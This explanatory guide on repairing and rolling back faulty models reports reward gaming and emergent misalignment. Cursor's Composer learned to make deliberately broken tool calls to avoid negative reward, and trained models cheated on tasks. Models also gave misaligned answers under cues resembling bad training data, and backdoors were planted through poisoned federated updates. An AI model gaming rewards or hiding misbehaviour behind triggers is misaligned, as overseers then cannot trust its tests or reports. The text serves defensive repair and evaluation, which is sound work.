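Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, repeated this kind of repair on a larger scale. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. They asked each model eight questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and sampled 100 answers to each. Then they repeated the questions with a system prompt containing instructions to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. The prompt contained no harmful request, but it resembled the setting of the insecure-code training data.

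After 10,000 good examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers on the ordinary test (the paper gives 0% in one place and 0.1% in another) and did about as well as the original GPT-4o on a standard test of truthfulness. With the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for a GPT-4o that had never trained on insecure code. The misaligned answers were concentrated on two of the eight questions. The researchers call this conditional misalignment, meaning misbehaviour that appears only when a prompt shares features with the bad training data.

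A rate of 0.41% is low compared with the original research, where coding cues raised the rate from 20% to 65% before any repair. Counter-training therefore removed nearly all the misbehaviour, even in the worst setting. Whether the remaining misbehaviour matters depends on the service. At a rate of 0.41%, a coding assistant that answered 100,000 comparable requests a day would give 410 bad answers.

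These results are compatible with OpenAI's because the tests were different. Wang and colleagues used 44 general questions without a coding cue, and both groups found that counter-training works on such questions. Dubiński and colleagues also used a different repair, general conversation, whereas the more successful of OpenAI's two repairs used secure code, which comes from the same setting as the fault. Secure code might therefore have removed more of the conditional misalignment, but neither experiment shows whether it did.

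Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model trained on bad data learns both a general tendency to misbehave and a specific tendency to misbehave in settings like the one it trained in. Counter-training on ordinary conversation works against the general tendency but provides few examples from the original setting. If that is right, the shop's counter-training should include plenty of conversations about storms and lost parcels, each with the correct answer.

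Retraining on imperfectly cleaned data can leave the same problem, and possibly a bigger one. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% good conversation, the model gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the coding prompt. Without the prompt, the rate stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was ordinary recipes for other dishes. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. An operator who retrains and misses some of the faulty data could easily overlook a fault like this.

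There is also evidence from training closer to that of commercial models. Dubiński and colleagues describe a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models had learned to cheat on tasks and become misaligned. Safety training on chat-like prompts reduced misalignment to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the models worked as agents, using tools to carry out tasks.

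### How well repairs last

Counter-training can also appear to work when it may have mostly taught the model to write longer answers. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The safe advice seemed to repair the model within about 40 examples, and the model stayed safe when the risky training resumed. But the safe answers in the training data were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the repaired model again. This was a small study of one model, but other operators could easily have the same problem, because good examples are easy to make longer and more careful than bad ones.

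Training on the exact opposite of the faulty data does not cancel its effect either. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) describes training Llama 3.1 on pairs of preferred and rejected answers that favoured unsafe behaviour. The researchers then swapped the preferred and rejected answers, trained the model again, and repeated the cycle for five rounds. Of the datasets they tried, the swapped pairs repaired the model best. But each repair left it less safe than the one before, until its safety scores levelled off, and its general usefulness declined modestly. An operator should therefore not plan on making the same repair every time the fault returns.

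Owners who saved checkpoints during the faulty training run may have a better option, which is to return to an earlier one. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with two training runs for each. Only two of the models became broadly misaligned in both runs, so broad misalignment is less universal than early results suggested. It also appeared late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, an earlier checkpoint showed no broad misalignment and had already learned at least 90% of the task. In the other two, the last checkpoint without broad misalignment had learned 75% and 87%.

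However, the task in these runs was writing insecure code, and the earlier checkpoints still did that. Going back to one removes the spread of a fault but keeps the narrow behaviour the model learned from the data. This would help the shop if an early checkpoint from Monday night applied the storm exception only to parcels lost in the storm, but it would not help an owner who wanted that narrow behaviour gone too. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that, under hostile prompts, an early-stopped version of one of the two consistently affected models behaved much like the fully trained version.

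### When the behaviour returns and the weights do not

Training can restore a behaviour without reversing the change that removed it. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is the sum of two weights, 6 and 3. Somebody sets the 6 to 0, and the model mostly stops refusing. Later training raises the 3 to 9, so the total is 9 again, but the edited weight is still 0.

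Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, found something similar in five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They located a direction associated with refusing in each model's internal signals, and edited the weights to remove or weaken it. They then fine-tuned the edited models on ordinary instructions and answers, of which roughly 0.1% were refusals. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests each model refused.

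| Model | Original | After the edit | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97 | 8 | 63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 | 1 | 51 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98 | 4 | 45 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 | 12 | 86 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60 | 4 | 62 |

On average, fine-tuning removed 69% of the edit's effect on behaviour, but no run reversed more than 0.79% of the edit to the weights. The models recovered in some other way, which Glass and colleagues did not identify. In separate runs with reinforcement learning, the models lost only 2% of the edit's effect, but those runs used different data and settings, so the difference does not show that one kind of training is safer than the other. What the training data rewards probably matters more than the kind of training. A similar edit that made answers shorter kept 73% of its effect on average under supervised fine-tuning, where the data contained little that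 favoured long answers.

After an operator repairs a model by editing its weights, routine fine-tuning may bring the old behaviour back through other weight changes, so checking that the edit is still there cannot confirm that the repair has held. Counter-training may leave the weight changes that caused the fault in the model, offset by newer ones. Further training could weaken the newer changes first, allowing the fault to return.

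Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested for such traces. They trained small language models towards a behaviour, trained them back until they scored about the same as at the start, and then repeated the original training. The longer the first training had lasted, the faster the models relearned the behaviour, even though their scores had matched before relearning. The result held for safe answers, emergent misalignment, and positive or negative film reviews.

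This can help or harm an operator. A model with a long history of good training may recover quickly after brief bad training, which fits OpenAI's result. But a model that trained on faulty data for a long time may relapse after a few more bad examples, even if it now passes every test. The shop should therefore prevent its nightly job from picking up the storm conversations again. Huang and colleagues also found that models trained on narrow, repetitive safety data lost their safety faster, which is a reason to vary the examples used for counter-training. Their experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning of models with up to 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in large commercial models is unknown.

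### Judging a repaired model

A model repaired by any method short of full retraining is a new version of a model known to have had problems. The procedure below is based on the evidence above.

1. Keep the faulty model and the data that caused the fault, in a place that no training job can read. The later steps need both.
2. Write test questions in pairs, one plain and one that imitates the faulty training data in its format, topic, wording and length. For the shop, the plain question might come from a customer who wants to return boots after 45 days. In the paired question, the same customer mentions last week's storm, although her parcel arrived on time. The right answer to both is no.
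3. Put the questions to the faulty model, the repaired model and, if possible, a model that never had the fault, such as the base model with the returns policy in its prompt. If the faulty model passes, the questions are too weak to detect the fault and need rewriting.
4. Collect enough answers. If a model misbehaves in 0.41% of its answers, a sample of 100 has only about a one-in-three chance of containing a bad one. It takes about 730 answers without a single failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.41%. The operator should count plain and imitating questions separately, because an average over both can hide a failure that occurs only with the cue.
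5. Test the abilities that the repair was supposed to preserve. If the assistant has forgotten the new range of shoes, the shop has gained little over starting again from the base model.
6. Train a disposable copy on a small amount of the faulty data, and do the same with the model that never had the fault. If the repaired model relapses much faster, traces of the old training probably remain.
7. Test the model in exactly the form that customers will use, including any compression. Glass and colleagues cite earlier research in which compressing a model brought back knowledge that it had supposedly unlearned. Repeat the tests after every later round of fine-tuning.

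Owners who can inspect a model's internal signals can run another check. Wang and colleagues identified a signal associated with toxic characters in fiction and other text, and strongly linked to emergent misalignment. It rose noticeably when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though behavioural tests showed no misalignment at that level. A high reading in a repaired model would be a reason to test further, even if all its answers so far had been good.

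The procedure is much weaker when nobody knows which data caused the fault, because the operator then has to guess what the imitating questions should look like, and the right cue may not be obvious. In one of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, models trained with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" sometimes claimed to be Hitler when the researchers told them never to adopt unexpected characters. An operator who has not found the faulty data should treat good results on general questions as weak evidence that the repair worked.

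## Rewinding a model that learns while it runs

An operator can roll an online learner back only to a saved checkpoint. Restoring a checkpoint discards everything the model has learned since, good and bad. Subtracting only the bad updates fails because later updates depended on them. The usual remedy is to restore the checkpoint and replay the events since then without the bad ones.

Suppose a music app's recommendation model learns continually from which songs listeners finish or skip. At 02:00, a new release of the phone software starts reporting skipped songs as finished. Training on these false reports makes the model recommend the skipped songs more often. Staff discover the fault at 20:00.

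### What the learner carries besides its weights

ByteDance's recommender Monolith, though a few years old, shows how much else an operator has to restore. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) explain in *Monolith* that most of such a model consists of embeddings, lists of numbers that each represent one user or one item. The tables of embeddings grow as new users and videos arrive. In the music app, midnight's model has no entry for a singer whose first song came out at 09:00. Monolith adds an entry only after the user or item has appeared a certain number of times and passed a partly random filter, and it deletes entries that have been inactive for too long. The operator therefore has to restore the counts and last-seen times as well as the tables.

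The optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, also stores information about past steps. With momentum, a common method, each step typically repeats 90% of the previous step's movement and adds a push from the new data. Suppose faulty events were moving a weight by 1 unit per step, and the operator restores the weight but not the momentum. Even if the new data add no push, the weight moves another 0.9 units in the faulty direction, then 0.81, and so on, for a total of nearly 9 units.

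A training example combines what the system knew when it showed an item with what the user did next. A purchase may come days after the recommendation, so Monolith keeps the first half of the example in memory or on disk until the second half arrives. If the operator loses this store in a rollback, late responses can't be matched to the recommendations that preceded them. As with the shop's nightly job, the operator also has to restore the learner's position in the data, which here is the event stream.

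Many online learners also explore by sometimes showing an uncertain item to learn from the response, and they often explore less as evidence accumulates. If a rollback restores midnight's weights but keeps the evening's lower exploration rate, the model has less evidence and collects new evidence more slowly.

Monolith keeps the model in two places. Training servers learn from events and send the serving machines the changed embeddings every few minutes. They send the rest of the network, which changes more slowly, about once a day. The serving copy therefore always contains parameters of different ages, which caused no noticeable loss of quality. But if an operator restored only the serving copy, the training servers would soon send it faulty embeddings again. Restoring only the training servers could fail too, because they send just the embeddings that new training has touched. For example,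 a listener who didn't open the app again until the weekend would still get recommendations based on a faulty embedding.

Newer designs can spread the learning over even more machines. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems* describes LiveUpdate (2025), which trains adapters on the machines that serve recommendations. This halves the overhead of updates compared with sending changes from a training cluster, but to roll back, the operator has to freeze learning and restore its earlier state on every serving machine.

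The code editor Cursor uses reinforcement learning on live use to train its Tab model, which suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. Under this rule, a suggestion has a positive expected reward only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

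Cursor now trains its larger coding model, Composer, in a similar way. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that Cursor could release an improved version as often as every five hours. Each version is a separate checkpoint, which Cursor tests before deployment. This makes the weights easier to restore than Monolith's, but the learner also includes the reward rules and the code that collects responses, and if the fault is in those, the restored model will learn it again.

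### The procedure

1. Freeze learning. The operator stops the training but goes on recording events, because the replay will need them. The choice is what to serve in the meantime: the frozen faulty model, an older checkpoint if it is still good enough, or a safe mode. A common mistake is to stop the training job and forget the job that copies its results to the serving machines.

2. Find when the fault began. The operator can look for a release or data change shortly before the symptoms, or put the same test questions to each saved checkpoint. The usual mistake is to count from the first complaint. Composer, for example, learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward never penalised it for code it had not written. Cursor caught this through monitoring and changed the reward, but the flaw in the reward was there before the number of edits fell.

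3. Choose the last clean checkpoint. For the music app this is midnight's. The operator may prefer an older one if the starting time is uncertain, at the price of a longer replay. The tempting mistake is to take the 06:00 checkpoint because it passes the tests. It contains four hours of corruption, which may be too little to show up yet.

4. Filter the bad events. The operator can delete them, correct them or keep them. If the phone also reported how many seconds of each song it played, the music app can turn most of the false "finished" reports back into skips, which is better than deleting them. Filtering by outcome is dangerous. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer had made an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). Composer then learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, since this avoided a negative reward. Jackson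 and colleagues fixed the problem by including the broken calls as negative examples.

5. Replay. The operator runs the corrected events through the restored checkpoint, on separate machines, in their original order. Processing more events at a time is faster but may change what the model learns. The mistake to avoid is leaving the replay connected to the live service, where it might send listeners yesterday's notifications again.

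6. Compare. The operator tests the replayed model against both the faulty one and midnight's, then tries it on a small share of listeners. The choice is how much evidence to demand while people are waiting. Testing on uncorrected data is an easy mistake to make, and the faulty model would probably win such a test, because it has learned to predict the false reports.

7. Resume learning. The operator can do this for all listeners at once or for a few first. Either way, the filter has to stay on until every phone has the corrected software. Many operators will want to delete the midnight checkpoint at this point to free up space, but they may need it again if the filter missed something.

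### How long it takes to catch up

The music app saves a checkpoint every six hours, starting at midnight. The last clean one was 20 hours old when staff discovered the fault, so they have 20 hours of events to replay. New events keep arriving in the meantime. If the replay runs at *s* times real speed, each hour of work clears *s* hours of events while one more hour's worth comes in. A backlog of *B* hours therefore takes

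**B / (s − 1)**

hours to clear. At five times real speed that is 20/(5 − 1) = 5 hours. The replay starts at 20:00 and catches up at 01:00, after processing 25 hours of events. At twice real speed it would take 20 hours, and at real speed it would never catch up.

Delay also makes recovery take longer. If staff need three hours to find the cause and start the replay at 23:00, they have 23 hours of events to process. That takes 5 hours 45 minutes, so they finish at 04:45. Distributing the updated model can add more time. A post from the engineering conference @Scale (2025) describes a recommendation system in which getting an updated model from training into service once took roughly three to six hours.

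Now suppose the company keeps each checkpoint for only 12 hours:

| Checkpoint | Condition | Age at 20:00 | Still available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00 | Clean | 20 hours | No |
| 06:00 | Corrupted | 14 hours | No |
| 12:00 | Corrupted | 8 hours | Yes |
| 18:00 | Corrupted | 2 hours | Yes |

The day's only clean checkpoint expired at noon, eight hours before anyone knew they would need it. Saving checkpoints more often would not have helped, since any extra ones from before 02:00 would have expired too. A company has to keep checkpoints for at least as long as a fault may go unnoticed, plus one interval between checkpoints. Here that means 18 + 6 = 24 hours, plus a margin for staff to decide.

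Keeping every checkpoint is expensive for a model of several terabytes, so it makes sense to keep all those from the last day or two and a few older ones. Suppose the music app also has an archived checkpoint from six days before the midnight one. Starting from there, it would have 164 hours of events to replay and, at five times real speed, would take 41 hours to catch up with live events. This works only if the event log goes back that far.

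Companies often design their checkpoints for recovering from crashes, when the newest copy is the best one to restore. *Check-N-Run* (Eisenman, Matam and colleagues, 2020) describes Facebook's system, which saved the model, the optimiser's state and the data reader's position, but by default kept only the last checkpoint of each run. To save space, it could store only the parts of the model that had changed, which in one large model was about 26% every half hour. A partial checkpoint is useless without the earlier copy it builds on, so a clean-up job must not delete that copy first.

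Monolith saves its training servers once a day, and Liu and colleagues were surprised to find almost no loss of quality from this. Their calculation is for server crashes. With 1,000 servers and a failure rate of 0.01% a day, one server fails every ten days. If the service has 15 million daily users, each failure loses a day's learning from about 15,000 of them. But a corrupted event stream can reach all 1,000 servers, so going back to the last snapshot could lose up to a day's learning from all 15 million users, unless the operator can replay the events.

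A rollback can be much faster if the operator notices the fault at once. Tencent's recommender Ekko keeps a slightly older, healthy copy of the model's values on separate servers. When its monitoring detects corruption, Ekko stops the training and writes back only the values that differ. It gives them new version numbers, because its servers keep the value with the highest number and would otherwise overwrite the restored ones. It then sends the restored model a little traffic and resumes training once the measurements return to normal. In a test reported in *Ekko* (Sima, Fu and colleagues, 2022), going back one minute took 6.4 seconds, compared with 1,157 seconds for reloading a full checkpoint. These times exclude detecting the fault and waiting for the servers to agree on their current values.

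Ekko detects corruption by comparing the main model with a baseline model, which learns from the same events a few minutes later and serves less than 1% of the traffic. This should work well for sudden damage, but it would probably miss the music app's fault. That fault builds up over hours, so the baseline would go wrong at almost the same pace. Both models would also appear to perform well, because the phones report skipped songs as finished.

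### Why replay does not reproduce the past

Replaying the same events from the same checkpoint can still produce a different model. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, because each sum rounds back to 1.00. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. GPUs, the chips that do most training, add many numbers in parallel, and the order can differ between runs. Training can magnify the resulting differences, even if they may be tiny at first. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit in the initial weights led to a vastly different final model.

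According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), engineers can use careful settings to make training repeatable on one platform and software release, though generally not across different chips or releases. *OPEN-1B* (2026) likewise says that a run may repeat exactly on the same GPU but produce different results from an identical run on another GPU model. An operator who borrows different machines for a fast replay should therefore expect different weights.

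Exact repetition also takes longer. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a method that fixes the order of addition but reduces the speed of matrix multiplication by about 20%. If this slowed the music app's whole replay from five times real speed to four, catching up would take 6 hours 40 minutes instead of 5 hours. Exact repetition is rarely worth that delay for a recommender, because a slightly different model may be just as good. Running the replay twice, if the company can afford it, is more useful because it shows how much the two results differ in tests. If the replayed model differs from an older one by about the same amount, the difference may mean nothing.

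Late responses cause larger differences. Suppose the clean checkpoint was taken at midnight. The app recommended a song an hour earlier, at 23:00, and the listener saved it to a playlist at 10:00 the next morning. A replay that reads only events from after midnight includes the save but not the recommendation it belongs to. The operator therefore has to restore the unmatched recommendations or start reading the log earlier.

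The replay may also have information that the live model lacked. If the app recommends a song at 03:00 and the listener saves it at 19:00, the live model may have treated the song as unwanted for most of the day. During the replay, both events are in the log, so the software can join them immediately. This usually improves training, but a replayed model that has seen the 19:00 save has an unfair advantage when tested on the morning's events.

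The newest events have the opposite problem, because many responses have not arrived yet. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source code-completion system that records a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds, even if the user is reading carefully and would have accepted after 12. A cut-off like this is sometimes necessary, but the replay should use the same one as live training so that the model doesn't learn from two definitions of a rejection.

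### The missing recommendations

Corrected events still record responses only to the songs that the faulty model offered. Suppose a healthy model would have offered a folk song to 1,000 listeners an hour, 30% of whom would have finished it, but the faulty model offered it to only 10 an hour. Over the 18 hours of the fault, the log would contain 180 offers of the song instead of 18,000. Even if those 180 listeners were typical, the replay could estimate the song's completion rate only to within about 7 percentage points, compared with 0.7 points from 18,000 offers. The estimate may also be biased if the faulty model selected unusual listeners. The log has no responses to replay for songs that the model never offered.

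The operator can give rare events more weight, counting each offer of the folk song 100 times. This corrects the balance between songs, but the estimate still comes from only 180 people. The weighting also requires a record of how likely the faulty model was to show each song. Microsoft's Decision Service, an early general system for this kind of learning, combined exploration with careful logging for this reason. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, wanted the data to be unbiased and the online learning to be reproducible. A company that always shows a small share of songs at random has some usable evidence about all of them, whatever its main model does.

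For Cursor's Tab model this is a stricter limit. The method that Jain describes calculates how to change the model from suggestions that the same model has just made. Once the weights change, the old suggestions no longer fit the calculation, so Cursor has to deploy the new version and collect fresh responses. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. If Cursor had to discard 18 hours of Tab's learning, it would need 9 to 12 new rounds to repeat it, which would take another 18 hours. Faster computers would help little, because users don't accept or reject suggestions five times as fast. (There are ways to learn from an older model's suggestions, but Jackson and colleagues warn that this adds difficulty and a greater risk of over-optimising.)

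### Recovering a poisoned model

Federated learning has a similar problem. In each round of training, many devices, such as phones, calculate updates to a shared model from their own data and send only the updates to a server, which combines them. An attacker who controls some of the devices can poison the model by sending harmful updates. Even after identifying those devices, the server's operator may not know in which round the attack began, and so may not be able to pick a checkpoint from before it.

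The safe solution is to remove the malicious devices and train again from the beginning, but every remaining device then has to repeat all its work. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, proposed a cheaper way. The server stores the model and every device's update from each round. During recovery it starts again with a new model and estimates what each honest device would have sent:

**estimated update = stored update + H × (recovered model − original model)**

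Here H describes how the device's update changes when the model changes. In the single-weight example from the previous section, the good data moved the weight from 5 to 4.5. The server subtracts updates, so the stored good update is 0.5. Without the faulty data the weight is still at 0, and replaying the stored update would move it to −0.5, the same wrong answer as before. With the correction, and H equal to 0.5 in this example, the estimated update is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0 − 5) = −2. Subtracting −2 moves the weight to the correct value, 2.

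In a real model, H is far too large to calculate exactly. FedRecover approximates it from recent rounds in which the devices did calculate their updates, and has them calculate exact updates periodically so that errors don't build up. In the standard settings, the devices calculate exact updates in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that, the last 5 rounds, and whenever an estimate looks abnormally large.

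The main experiment used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, with 100 devices and 2,000 rounds. When 40 of the devices were malicious, they planted a backdoor that made the model misread every image with a certain mark. After recovery, the backdoor worked on 1% of marked images, and the model misread 7% of ordinary test images. Training from scratch gave the same results, but FedRecover saved the devices 88% of the work on average. Replaying the stored updates without correction produced models that did little better than guessing.

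These results require a trustworthy server that has a list of the malicious devices, although the method tolerated a fair number of mistakes in that list. Enough honest devices must also still be available for the exact rounds. The mathematical guarantee requires a simple kind of error function that neural networks generally do not have, so the evidence for neural networks comes from experiments on small models.

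Storage is another obstacle. With 100 devices and 2,000 rounds, the server keeps 200,000 updates, which take up 800 TB for a model with a billion 4-byte weights. *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (2026), which proposes a rival method, criticises earlier approaches for requiring impractical amounts of history or leaving some of the malicious influence in the model.

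FedRecover also doesn't solve the music app's problem with missing recommendations, because a recommender's mistakes change the data it later learns from. The images in FedRecover's experiments were the same whatever the model predicted.

### Tay

Rewinding is sometimes pointless because the model would meet the same users again. Microsoft launched Tay, an experimental chatbot, on Twitter on Wednesday 23 March 2016. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Within 24 hours hostile users had got Tay to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. The company had apologised by Friday, according to *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016).

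Microsoft could presumably have restored Wednesday morning's version of Tay, but the same people could have corrupted it again by Thursday. Some of the offensive posts had nothing to do with learning. Neowin reported that users could tell Tay to repeat what they had written. Restoring older weights would not have removed that function, which was part of the product. Microsoft said it would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent.

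On 30 March Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter while testing it, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Tay posted messages about drugs, and Microsoft took it offline again. A company that withdraws a model should also revoke the model's access to the public account, so that a test cannot put it back into service.

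## Choosing between rollback, retraining and a hold

An operator with a clean old version still has to decide whether to use it, because drift may have made it less accurate since it was replaced. The alternatives are to retrain on recent data or to hold the current model while staff find out what went wrong.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a courier company uses a model to predict which parcels will arrive late, so that it can warn customers. On the day the company replaced the old version, that version was wrong about 3% of parcels. Roads and traffic keep changing, so its error rate grows by 0.1 percentage points a day. The new version has a fault and is wrong about 6% of parcels. Rolling back reduces errors only if

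**e + g × a < f**

where e is the old version's error rate at replacement, g is the daily growth, a is the number of days since replacement, and f is the faulty model's error rate. Here 3 + 0.1a has to be less than 6, so the old version wins for 30 days. After 40 days it would be wrong about 7% of parcels, and rolling back would make the service worse. The company should then hold the faulty model until a retrained one is ready, or switch to simple rules if neither version is acceptable.

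Switching also costs staff time and may interrupt the service. Call this cost S. If the company makes n predictions a day, each error costs c, and a repaired model will be ready in T days, the rule becomes

**e + g × a + S / (n × c × T) < f**

With S = $500, n = 100,000, c = 10 cents and T = 3, the extra term is about 1.7 percentage points, and the old version wins for only 13 days instead of 30. If the repair took 30 days, the extra term would be less than 0.2 points. (This assumes that both versions get worse at the same speed while the company waits.)

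Different kinds of error rarely cost the same. Suppose a missed late parcel costs $1 in complaints and a false warning costs 5 cents. Per 1,000 parcels, the old version now misses 20 late ones and gives 30 false warnings, which costs $21.50. The faulty version makes more errors but is cheaper to keep, because it misses only 5 late parcels and gives 55 false warnings, which costs $7.75.

The old version's current error rate is the hardest number to estimate, because conditions seldom change at a steady pace. The company would do better to measure it by running the old version on recent parcels whose arrival times are already known.

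### Changed world or corrupted data

A rising error rate does not show which response is right. Suppose a bridge closes for repairs and parcels that cross the river take longer, but the delivery model still predicts that they will be on time. Or suppose the company's map supplier starts sending distances in miles instead of kilometres. An 80-kilometre trip appears as 50, and the model again predicts that late parcels will be on time. The error monitor may show the same curve in both cases.

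The bridge closure is real drift that the model needs to learn from, but the switch to miles is data corruption. Actual delivery times have not changed, so a model that adapts to the new numbers learns something false. It may then perform well but fail as soon as the supplier corrects the mistake.

| What has happened | What the error monitor shows | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge has closed | More errors | Retrain once enough parcels have taken the detour |
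| Distances are in miles, and the model has not retrained | More errors | Hold the model and correct the data |
| Distances are in miles, and the model has retrained on them | Few errors until somebody corrects the data | Correct the data and roll back at the same time |
| A new version is worse for another reason | More errors after its release | Roll back if the old version passes the break-even rule |

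Rollback alone does not help with corrupted data, because the old version receives the same wrong distances.

Software can detect some corruption from the inputs alone. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that raises an alarm when an input's average or variability moves far outside its usual range, when too many values are missing, or when a value stops changing. The check caught 99.9% of the corrupted records in a test with random values, but only 0.5% in a test that the researchers designed to evade it by changing the units in part of the data and leaving some values missing. It could miss the courier's miles in the same way, especially if only some of the distances were wrong.

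### How late answers mislead the monitor

An operator needs labels (the right answers) to measure accuracy, and these often arrive late. Suppose the courier learns five days after each prediction whether the parcel was late. It releases the faulty version on 1 June, but the accuracy chart shows only the old version's results until 6 June. If the courier rolls back on 8 June, the chart will keep showing the faulty version's errors until 13 June. Staff might conclude that the rollback had failed and revert to an even older version. They can avoid this by recording which version made each prediction and charting each version's accuracy separately.

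Checks on the inputs have no such delay, so Sadeghian and colleagues run the two kinds of check on separate schedules. Comparing the new model's predictions with the old model's also needs no labels. After a real change in the world, a good new model should disagree with an outdated one, so frequent disagreement is not enough reason to roll back. The researchers therefore abort a trial on this evidence only if the new model gives the same answer every time while the old model's answers still vary.

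### A policy with three responses

Sadeghian and colleagues combined these ideas in a policy that can retrain, alert staff or roll back. It retrains only when three conditions, or gates, hold:

1. A drift detector has reported a change.
2. Labels have arrived for at least 70% of the planned training data, all of it from after the change.
3. The current model's accuracy has fallen by a set amount, 5 percentage points in the main tests.

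If the detector reports a change but either of the other conditions fails, the policy sends an alert and keeps the current model. A retrained model has to pass a canary in two stages. At any time, the policy is in one of five states:

| State | Which model serves | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Normal service | The current model | If all three gates pass, the policy retrains and starts a canary |
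| First canary stage | The new model handles 20% of cases | After 300 labelled cases, the second stage begins |
| Second canary stage | The new model handles every case | After 600 labelled cases, the policy promotes or discards it |
| Soft hold, after poor performance | The old model | Retraining may resume after 1,500 cases, or sooner if accuracy falls severely |
| Hard hold, after corrupted data | The old model | Retraining may resume after 200 clean cases in a row, or after 5,000 cases |

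The policy rolls back during either canary stage if the new model does clearly worse than the old one, if corruption persists, or if labels take too long to arrive. It also rolls back a model that does worse than always guessing the most common answer. It promotes the new model only if some evidence favours it. If there are 100 cases that exactly one of the two models gets right, the new model must be right in at least 55 of them.

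In the tests, a full retraining cycle lasted about 6,390 cases. Labels arrived 800 cases late, and collecting enough of them for training took 2,690 cases. The two canary stages took another 3,700. If the world changes again during the cycle, the new model may already be outdated when it is promoted.

### Where the policy won and lost

The researchers tested the policy on 13 streams of data, eight real and five that they made by adding changes or corruption to real ones. The real streams cover electricity, insects, forest cover, weather, airlines and poker hands. The policy had six rivals:

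- never retrain
- retrain every 2,700 cases
- retrain whenever the detector reports a change
- send alerts but never retrain
- retrain on detection, with a canary and rollback but without the other gates
- retrain on detection if the expected benefit exceeds the cost

The last of these uses its own break-even rule, retraining only when that would cost less than the errors it is expected to prevent. If accuracy has fallen by 5 points and changes usually come 3,000 cases apart, retraining is expected to prevent 150 errors (5% of 3,000).

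Each policy's score was

**correct predictions − r × (retrains + 0.05 × alerts + 0.2 × rollbacks)**

where r is the cost of one retrain, measured in wrong predictions. Before the tests, according to the researchers' own records, they had predicted that their policy would never do meaningfully worse than the simpler ones. They also expected it to do much better when labels were scarce, retraining was expensive or inputs were corrupted.

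The prediction failed. At the reference cost of r = 1, the policy with the best average score on each stream was one that retrained on a schedule or at every detection. Removing the canary, and with it rollback, from the three-response policy raised the score on 11 of the 13 streams, lowered it on one and made no difference on the other.

The low penalty for retraining explains much of this. At r = 1, it is no larger than the penalty for a single wrong prediction, so almost any retrain is worth trying. On the forest-cover stream, the policy without a canary retrained 99 times per run instead of about 61 and scored 14,242 points more. The canary had discarded many models that would have been worth keeping. Ignoring the penalties for alerts and rollbacks, the 38 extra retrains would cancel the gain only if the penalty for each equaled that for about 370 wrong predictions.

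At higher costs, the three-response policy beat three of its rivals (never retraining, retraining on a schedule and retraining at every detection) on four streams:

| Stream | Source data | Range of r in which the policy beat all three |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption followed by real drift | Electricity | 41 to 1,013 |
| Sudden drift | Electricity | 237 to 961 |
| Gradual drift | Forest cover | 162 to 1,984 |
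| Unaltered real data | Forest cover | 146 to 1,706 |

Below these ranges the drawbacks of the canary and gates outweigh their benefits, and above them it is best to leave the model alone. Four other streams had no such range, and on the remaining five the result depended on which cases the canary received. The four streams that did have a range come from only two sets of source data, so they are weaker evidence than four independent successes would be. The rival that weighs costs against benefits was also hard to beat. The three-response policy was ahead of it on five streams at both r = 100 and r = 1,000, but clearly behind on seven at r = 1,000.

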